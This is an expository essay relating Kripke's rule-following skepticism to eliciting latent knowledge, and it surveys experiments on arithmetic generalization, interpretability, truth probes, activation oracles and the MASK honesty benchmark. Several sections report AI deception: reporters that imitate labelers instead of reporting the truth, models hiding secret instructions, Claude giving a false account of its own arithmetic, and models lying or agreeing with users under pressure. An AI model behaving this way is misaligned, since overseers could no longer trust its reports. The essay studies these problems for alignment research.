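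A cleverer check could still defeat the prior. Suppose that 30 gates could verify all 80 gates of the non-human part, perhaps by testing the results of a few computations. The simulator would then have 130 gates and work only with the full predictor, so its penalty would be 130, and the prior would prefer it even to the translator with 150 gates. The people who proposed the prior argue that such a check would be hard to build. If the check also had a short description, "the smallest thing that passes this check" would be a short description of the predictor's non-human part. That would contradict their assumption that training had already found the simplest predictor. But they can't completely rule out a check with few gates and a long description.

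They present the prior as an improvement and don't claim that it solves the worst case. The breaker can always describe a world where the translator exceeds the limit. Nobody knows how large any of these numbers would be for a real predictor.

### ARC's work since 2022

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic in 2021. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By the end of 2022, ARC had shifted its work from ranking reporters to explaining predictors.

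The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) sets out the new approach, in which developers start from scenes where the diamond stays on camera because it really is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce those pictures. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies. That change could trigger an alarm without any reporter answering a question. It is hard to define an explanation and to find one in a large network, and ARC had no adequate definition at the time.

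David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, questioned the plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Among other obstacles, he thought it would be extremely hard to divide limited effort among the many things a full explanation would have to cover. A later commenter replied that the plan had become much more concrete over the previous year and no longer seemed to require this.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting how often each result occurs. If one input in a billion is a tampered scene, a million samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including one, so a method that works from the weights could be much more useful. The center has since launched a public contest to improve estimates of the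 outputs of simple networks with random weights. By August 2026 its returning executive director had committed the center to finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment, as described in *Returning to ARC*.

Other researchers are still working on how to choose between the two reporters, though not necessarily with a prior. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how well each example was overseen, then asking it after training to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center raised a worst-case objection to similar contest entries. A network that learns how labels vary with the evaluator's quality may learn only how the labels were produced, so its answers could be wrong for an evaluator better than any who could have produced those labels.

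### Training priors and the replies to Kripke

A training prior is an example of the causal use of simplicity. Developers can use it to predict which network is likely to result, but not to explain what makes that network compute one function and not another. Suppose they train 100 reporters from different random starting weights, with a penalty that strongly favors the direct translator, and get 90 translators and 10 simulators. Before examining a particular reporter, they can reasonably be 90% confident that it will print "no" in the tampered scene. But all 10 simulators will print "yes", even though the penalty made simulators unlikely.

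Likewise, a network that learned the less simple function by luck has still learned it. In the world with eight layers, where the penalty favors the simulator, training might occasionally produce a direct translator, which would report the theft as reliably as any other. In Christiano's words, the weights "screen off the training process", which means that anyone who has the weights can explain what the network does without knowing how training produced them.

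Lewis's naturalness ranks the functions that an interpreter may attribute to a finished system, regardless of how probable that system was. A complexity penalty ranks reporters by how much machinery each needs beyond what the predictor already computes, so the two rankings can disagree. If seven layers separate the predictor's concepts from ours, the reporter that tracks diamonds needs more machinery than the alternative, although the extra layers don't make diamonds any less natural.

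Christiano and colleagues suggest a use of speed that doesn't depend on the history of training. If a reporter is the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well, that fact could serve as a certificate that its answer to a new question is good. This evidence is only as strong as the argument that translating is faster than every way of cheating. It also presupposes a standard for good answers. They admit that they can't say precisely what a correct translation should do in general, so they work with cases like the Game of Life, where it is obvious which cells make up an object.

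One contest entry, which proposed penalizing abrupt changes in a reporter's answers, resembles Shaw's reply to Kripke's skeptic. The Alignment Research Center describes a series of thefts in which a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up unseen between two frames of the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator prints "no" all ten times. A human simulator prints "no" nine times and then "yes", although the tenth theft hardly differs from the ninth. Shaw could say that the translator's answers are the more uniform continuation and point to the simulator's abrupt change, which he could not do with a single tampered scene.

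But the penalty needs a measure of how much the scene has changed, and the developers would have to take it from the predictor's state. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in the world. By that measure, the direct translator may be the reporter whose answers change sharply when the scene changes little. This is a practical form of Kuusela's objection to Shaw that what counts as doing the same depends on the rule.

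Speed has no obvious counterpart in the debate about Kripke. He considers ten kinds of fact, and the time someone takes to answer is not one of them. Nobody relies on it, since which function is faster depends on which sums count. For numbers below 57, quus looks slower than addition because it takes an extra step to check their size. But for two numbers with a thousand digits each, writing "5" is much quicker than adding them. If only the woman's past sums count, the fastest method may be to memorize them, which gives no answer for 68 + 57.

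Slowness doesn't seem to change what anyone means, either. A child who adds on her fingers means the same by "plus" as an accountant, and still does after she learns a quicker method. Timing could still be evidence of how she gets her answers. If she hesitated whenever a number was close to 57, a psychologist might suspect she was checking for something.

Philosophers who care how a system produces its answers often rank methods in the opposite order from a speed prior. A strong enough penalty on computation time would select a lookup machine like Blockhead, which most of them don't consider intelligent.

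## Experiments on which arithmetic function a network has learned

A memorized table, addition and quus can all fit the same finite list of sums. Researchers can find out which of them a network computes by giving it sums that were not in its training data and checking the answers with a calculator. A reporter's answers about tampered scenes are harder to check.

### Sums longer than any in training

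Barman and colleagues further trained six language models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, on 50,000 additions each. The numbers had up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits, depending on the model. They then tested each model on sums of numbers within its digit limit, one or two digits over it, and three or four digits over it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over three training runs.

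| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Within the limit | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Plain text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Auxiliary embeddings | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
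| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Auxiliary embeddings | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The table includes three of the six remedies tested. The column decoder lines up the digits of the two numbers and produces the answer from the units digit leftward. Auxiliary embeddings add a numerical signal to the text of each number and come with extra training on features such as carries. Abacus gives the network each digit's column.

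They tested the other three remedies on a different question, whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained a network on each intermediate step of the procedure, and changed the formula a network uses to weight the parts of its input. Stating the rule helped with short and moderately long sequences, and training on the steps helped with longer ones, but accuracy still collapsed eventually in both cases.

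Kripke's argument doesn't predict that performance will collapse on longer sums, although Barman and colleagues write that it does so "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's skeptic doesn't doubt that the woman will answer 125, and would raise the same challenge about a network that added correctly at every length. A collapse isn't inevitable either, since in the binary addition experiment described earlier, training on sums of up to twenty symbols instead of ten almost eliminated the quus-like deviation.

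The collapse does show that each of these networks computes a definite function other than addition. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so each network has one fixed answer to every sum it can receive. A single wrong answer proves that this function isn't addition, and the weights determined this before anyone tried the longer sums. If the question is only which function the network computes, this is the kind of fact the skeptic says is missing.

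He can still reply that the network means addition and is bad at long sums, as Smith is bad at carrying, and the accuracy figures can't refute him. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines two difficulties, representing longer numbers and applying the procedure to them. They trained a simple detector to read the last digit of the sum from inside Llama-3.2-1B. When the model had plain training, the detector was right 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the model was trained with auxiliary embeddings, the detector was right 84.8% of the time, but the model still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right, so having the digit available inside the network was not enough to produce correct answers.

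The Abacus result bears on the separate question of why training produces one function and not another. The same model, trained on sums of the same lengths, got none of the longest sums right without column labels and about a third of them right with them. The examples determined how the model continued to longer sums only in combination with the network's design and training.

### Stating a rule and applying it

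In another experiment, Barman and colleagues tested whether ten models could state a general rule and then use it. They paired 214 grade-school word problems with variants that had the same structure but a new setting and new numbers. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model had to produce the formula (a − b − c)d and then apply its own formula to a variant about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day.

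Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the variants directly. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. With inputs as large as 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B still produced a correct formula more than 85% of the time, but only 2.3% of its final answers were right.

Barman and colleagues conclude that models haven't fully learned to use abstraction. Another explanation is that many of these models could state the rule but then miscalculated. Of the 191 formulas that Qwen3-32B got right, 181 led to a correct answer with ordinary numbers, but only 90 did with the very large ones. When the researchers gave the model the values of the variables and asked for the answer directly, it did hardly better, with 45.3% correct. If a person wrote the right formula but made a mistake multiplying 13-digit numbers, we would say she knew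 the rule.

This design comes closer than the digit test to giving a network a standard of its own, because 101 of Qwen3-32B's answers were wrong by a formula that it had produced itself. The skeptic will ask what fixes the meaning of the minus sign in that formula, just as he asked what the woman meant by "count". These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and the researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' option to reason at length before answering.

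*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that we credit a child with multiplication when her working shows the right method, even if she makes a few errors. But it warns that a language model's written steps are only more output, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to record the state after each step. On five-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 answers right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a zero at every step, so its record led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

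### Reading addition from the weights

Researchers can work out what a network's weights do instead of relying on its written steps. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small transformer that adds modulo 113, so it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 68 + 57, the correct answer is 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and they trained the network on 30% of them.

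The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network first memorized its examples and later learned to add. It therefore computed two different functions at different times, and both fit the training data, as quus and addition both fit the woman's past sums.

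The later method treats numbers as positions on circles. On one circle, each step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. If we ignore complete turns, 68 is at 48/113 of a turn and 57 is at 7/113. Adding the two positions gives 55/113, which is the position of 12.

One circle isn't enough, because 20 sits at 54/113, right next to 12. The network therefore also uses circles with steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the circle with steps of 35, the numbers 12 and 20 are almost opposite each other. The network gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

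> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, and no other c does as well on all five circles.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening in the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved its performance. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula lowered the loss on new questions.

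An engineer who read the weights partway through training could also have expected a change that was not yet visible in the network's answers. The circular mechanism grew steadily while most answers to new questions were still wrong, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorized part. A pressure toward small weights caused this removal, and without that pressure the improvement didn't occur.

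Calling the network's function "addition" still depends on how the experimenters interpret its symbols. The network receives 113 arbitrary symbols, and the experimenters decided that one of them stands for 68. If somebody instead read symbol number t as the remainder of 4^t after division by 227, the same table of answers would be a multiplication table modulo 227. The slide rule has the same ambiguity. The weights determine which symbol comes out for each pair of symbols, but not which numbers the symbols stand for.

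### One algorithm or two

Several algorithms may compute the same arithmetic function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two methods. In the Clock method, the network adds the two numbers' angles on a circle, as Nanda and colleagues had found. In the Pizza method, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out the sum from the midpoint's direction.

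If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, the point halfway between them lies close to the center and its direction is hard to determine. A network that uses this method needs several circles to make up for the errors. When the researchers kept only one circle, a Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three it got 91.4%, and with all six it got every sum right.

According to Zhong and colleagues, which method a network learns depends on its width and on how much it uses attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position in the input use information from other positions. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to learn it. Many networks used neither method.

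Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They examined whole groups of units together in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the internal states formed the same filled disc, the pattern that halfway points make. After comparing hundreds of such mechanisms, they concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They build on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which argued that several kinds of network converge on a single method.

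The two teams had the same weights and agreed about every answer the networks give, but they disagreed about which algorithm the networks run. Part of this dispute is empirical, since anyone can measure the shape of the internal states. But whether two networks run "the same algorithm" also depends on which differences between them we ignore, and the weights don't determine which ones we should ignore.

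Training examples do even less to determine what a network learns. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks learned to add numbers that were each a single token. Several strategies worked, and the resulting internal representations varied randomly with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### Proofs about every input

Someone who has worked out a network's algorithm may want a guarantee that it covers all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such guarantees for 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The task was to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

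The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which determines its exact accuracy and the full extension of the function it computes. Accuracy averaged 99.92%, so the average network gives a wrong answer on roughly 13,000 inputs, and the researchers could list them all.

A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. It must be right on the input 60, 12, 31, 44 if it is right on simpler lists that contain 60, end in 44, and otherwise use only 12s or only 31s. This follows from how this type of network combines its inputs. The researchers can therefore check the simpler lists and skip most of the others.

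| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. Wherever the explanation doesn't account for part of a network, the proof has to assume that this part does as much harm as it could, so the 70.2% in the last row doesn't mean that the networks are wrong 30% of the time.

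The engineer who summarized her reporter in a few words can use these proofs to test her summary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, because accuracy gives a better guarantee and simplicity gives a shorter proof. If "it passes on the predictor's picture" left out something important, a proof based on it would guarantee very little. Two summaries that supported equally good proofs could still differ on whether the 13,000 wrong answers are mistakes.

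### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

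When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. Like a human simulator's answers, the model's explanation matches what a person would expect to hear.

Kripke's skeptic asked what the woman meant by the words she used to describe her procedure. The problem in the Claude case is more mundane, because the description is false. Developers who asked a reporter whether it translates the predictor's state or imitates the labelers would have to check its answer against its internal workings and allow for the limits of their tools. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artifact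 of the method.

Looking inside a network can also help locate an error. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. The same 28 units in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

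To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. When the question was "six months after August", the model answered the addition problem with 14. They did the same with questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the correct month is June. The model gave the correct sum in 63% of these trials, so it had often added correctly and then converted the sum to the wrong month.

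This gives engineers a better reason to speak of a mistake than the wrong answer alone would. They can point to a step that worked, a later step that didn't, and a repair that might fix the failed step without changing the one that worked. But nobody has located the step that fails in Barman and colleagues' digit test.

But the copied state is also ambiguous. The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. It represents numbers by their positions in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same position in every one. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months, because the sums are always small. We could say that the state stands for 14 or for any number ending in 14, and both descriptions fit every question about months equally well.

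### How researchers measure simplicity

Pressure toward small weights helped Nanda and colleagues' network stop memorizing, which raises the question of whether training favors simple functions in general. Mingard and colleagues found a bias toward simple functions in networks with random weights, measuring simplicity by compressibility.

Such a measure applies to a function's outputs, and its ranking can differ from our sense of which rule is simpler. In a table of quus for every pair of numbers from 0 to 112, 56 of the 113 rows consist entirely of 5s, and each of the other rows ends in 56 more. A compressor that saves space on repetition would probably shorten this table more than the same table for addition, even though addition had by far the shorter program in the language with "plus" built in. A measured bias toward compressible outputs therefore doesn't explain why a network would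 learn addition and not quus, and might even be a reason to expect quus.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Mingard also co-wrote, adds that a bias toward simple functions doesn't guarantee correct answers on new inputs. The bias helps if the function people want is simple in the same sense, and probably hurts if the data are closer to random. Researchers can calculate both tables for addition and compare them, but they can't write out the true answers for tampered scenes in the vault, so they can't check whether those answers compress better than people's beliefs.

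### What the experimenters knew in advance

The researchers in all these studies knew which function they wanted before they began. Barman and colleagues could check whether any sum was correct, and Gross and colleagues' proofs measure agreement with the true maximum. Feucht and colleagues specified a model of the calculation with the sum as one of its variables, then trained their method to find the part of the network that behaved like that variable.

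In each experiment, the researchers use this knowledge as the standard for correct answers. They count wrong answers to long sums as failures because they asked for addition. The skeptic wanted a fact about the network that would make those answers failures, but the researchers did not need to look for one.

The vault's developers know what they want too, but they can't tell which answers are right in tampered scenes. They could still check some properties of a reporter without knowing where the diamond is. In the reporter with two weights, t was the predictor's signal for the diamond and s was its signal for what the screen shows. Developers could try to prove that changing s alone never changes the reporter's answer. The human simulator would fail this test. A reporter that passed would depend on t, but the developers would still have to establish that t follows the diamond in scenes that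 nobody can check.

A proof like this is feasible for two weights. Gross and colleagues' networks have only one layer, yet when the researchers tried to shorten the proofs, the worst-case errors multiplied, sometimes until the guarantee was useless. In a reporter attached to a large predictor, such errors could build up over many more layers.

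## Experiments that separate truth from predicted human belief

Researchers can use language models and questions with known answers to test methods for telling a direct translator from a human simulator. They train only on questions where the truth matches what some person would say. They then pick or construct questions where the two differ, and check whether the answers or internal states follow the truth or the person's answer. The person might be a fictional expert, a user with a wrong answer, or a labeler who makes predictable mistakes.

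Many of these experiments use probes to read a network's activations, the numbers its units output as it processes a text.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn to reproduce human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by replacing labels with the constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

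For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and recorded a language model's activations for both. From each "yes" text's activations they subtracted the average over all the "yes" texts, and they did the same for "no", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, here called p_yes and p_no. Training adjusted the probe to lower this loss:

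> (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p_yes is 0.9 and p_no is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

Burns and colleagues tested the probe on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

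They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. This weakens the evidence that the probe had found something like the direct translator's source inside a model that was giving false answers.

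### Why any yes-or-no rule can score perfectly

Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it perfectly. The proof is short:

1. Choose any rule h that assigns 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no") to each question.
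2. Take a probe with p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h.
3. The first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
4. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0, and so is the second term.
5. The loss is therefore zero, which is the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

In the vault, h could be the truth, what a human would believe, or the size hybrid. The loss compares the two versions of each question but never compares one question with another, so a rule can change its behavior between questions without penalty. For 1,000 questions, 2^1000 rules get a perfect score.

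Real probes don't output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the probabilities in between. Any probe can be made to follow any other rule by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves on each question where the probe and the rule disagree. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the pair's sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The second term of the original loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues made this term symmetric, and with their version the loss is 0.02 before and after the swap.

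This is the quus argument applied to a method that people use, and it has the same limit. The theorems show that the bad probes exist, but most of them may be impossible to build by only weighing and adding activations, and training may not find the rest. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which rules CCS finds in practice.

### Probes that follow a character's opinion

One experiment used movie reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each review. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, the accuracy of the unsupervised probes on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

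Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random word with an opinion. The text introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and after the review it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment badly. This looks like the outcome ARC feared, a detector that tracks what a person thinks, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a more mundane explanation. Each text ended with a proposed answer, and the probes may only have detected whether that word matched the word in Alice's opinion.

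In a third experiment, the probe had to identify the topic of a passage. The prompt didn't state Alice's opinion on that passage, but it explained that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company", and it gave a few examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies, while CCS stayed fairly accurate on everything else. Those probes had learned a hybrid, truth-except-about-companies, which resembles quus in matching the standard function except on certain inputs. They differed from the more accurate probes only in their random starting weights.

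Other unsupervised methods mostly gave correct answers in this third experiment, and so did every method on a model trained to follow instructions. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the right answer, but something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what many different groups believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too.

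### Models trained to give wrong answers for Bob

Labels help if people have them for some questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on labeled questions would still track the truth when the model's output did not. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models.

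Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the text and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition set, Bob approves a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 68 + 57, he would accept 225 and reject 125. In another set, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, a mistake people really make.

The researchers trained probes only on texts with Alice, where the model's output matches the correct answer. A probe could therefore learn to track either the correct answer or what the model is about to print, and texts with Bob distinguish these possibilities because the two differ there.

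Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on Bob's hardest questions, and a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hardest questions. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

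| Probe | Training questions | Test questions | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best method with labels | Alice's | Bob's | 89% |
| Best method with labels | Alice's easy ones | Bob's hard ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | Bob's hard ones | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | Bob's hard ones | 15% |

CCS did much worse when it could train on every question, although its supposed advantage was that it didn't need labels for the hard ones.

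Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on familiar questions as it does at the best layer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" also tests a simple version of ARC's proposed alarm. The detectors recorded what the probes normally output on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual outputs. Without training on examples of Bob, the best detector distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

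These are the most encouraging results in this line of work, but the models had learned Alice's answers as well as Bob's, including her correct answers to hard questions. A signal for "what Alice would say" would therefore score the same as a signal for the truth. The vault's predictor lacks this advantage because nobody has trained it to give correct answers about tampered scenes under any character's name.

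### From easy questions to hard ones

Later studies examined more closely how well probes generalize beyond their training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, at least in capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones and on question answering. The paper warns that such probes are probably detecting "an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and factual, objective truths".

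Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights and measured a statement's difficulty by the number of steps needed to check it. The easiest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France", and harder ones required counting the German cities in a list or doing up to three arithmetic operations. Probes became much less reliable on new tasks once checking a statement took a few steps.

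In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on the easiest statements was nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, it got almost every negated statement backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, for example. By the middle layers it handled both kinds. A developer who tested the early probe only on sentences without "not" would have missed the problem.

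In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on an easier task still works when the text contains a distraction like Alice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They compared unsupervised methods with a probe trained on labels for an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

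The result was starker for political statements. Each statement had one label for whether it was accurate and another for which political side it came from, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced answers that matched the political label better than the accuracy label. The exceptions combined many probes.

Another kind of experiment trains the model's answers instead of a probe. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to say in a second reply whether their first answer was true, in the hope that this would also make them honest about hidden objectives. To find out why this works, the researchers collected very difficult questions on which the model was wrong in all ten attempts and gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief.

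Training the model to make admissions that were true but contradicted its belief mostly failed to make it more broadly honest. Much of that broader honesty returned when the admissions matched its belief but were false. This fits Friedl and colleagues' distinction between honest and truthful answers, and it suggests a risk for the vault. If the operator secretly swaps in a replica that the predictor can't detect and labels the scene "gone", her label is true but could teach the reporter to do something other than report what the predictor has worked out.

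### Activation oracles

Unlike a probe, which answers one fixed question, ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question. The closest thing to it in current research is an activation oracle, a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. The examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and tasks of predicting the text before or after the activations.

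They then tested the oracles on models that had been separately trained to have something to hide. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from such models.

| What the oracle had to find | Model examined | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret word that the model hints at but never prints | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside |
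| A coded instruction that the model follows but doesn't reveal | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside |
| Facts about fictional people | Three open models | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |
| Facts about fictional people | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | Similar with less varied training |

The gains are real, but the answers are wrong too often for an owner to act on them. The oracles also usually answer even when they have little evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't train them to express uncertainty.

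*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can also cheat by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone, much as a human simulator answers from the predicted video. The test with fictional people guarded against this, because the text contained only a name and the facts existed only in the model's weights.

None of these tests includes a case where the truth differs from what people believe. An oracle trained on the question "Is this statement true?" learns from statements whose truth people have settled, so its training fits both rules ARC worried about.

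### Agreement and pressure in released models

In an arithmetic experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released, had a false-agreement rate of 47.4% when judging whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. A model of this size can add 3 and 4, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. However, a general habit of printing "correct" would look the same as deference to the user.

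The researchers then trained the model with rewards from imaginary evaluators. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The model was also given a label indicating how easily the evaluator was swayed. Afterward they tested it with a label that had never appeared in training, for an evaluator who can't be swayed. The false-agreement rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. The 21.6% average covers nine training runs, of which six learned to use the label and three didn't.

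Although the strictest evaluators were new to the model, the best response to them was still to reject wrong sums, which already scored better whenever s was below 1. The experiment therefore doesn't test ARC's worry about ideal evaluators.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what a model states from what it appears to believe by comparing its answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions about the same facts. No model in the main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60), which shows that knowing more doesn't by itself make a model's statements more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, and lying under pressure isn't the same as telling users what they already think.

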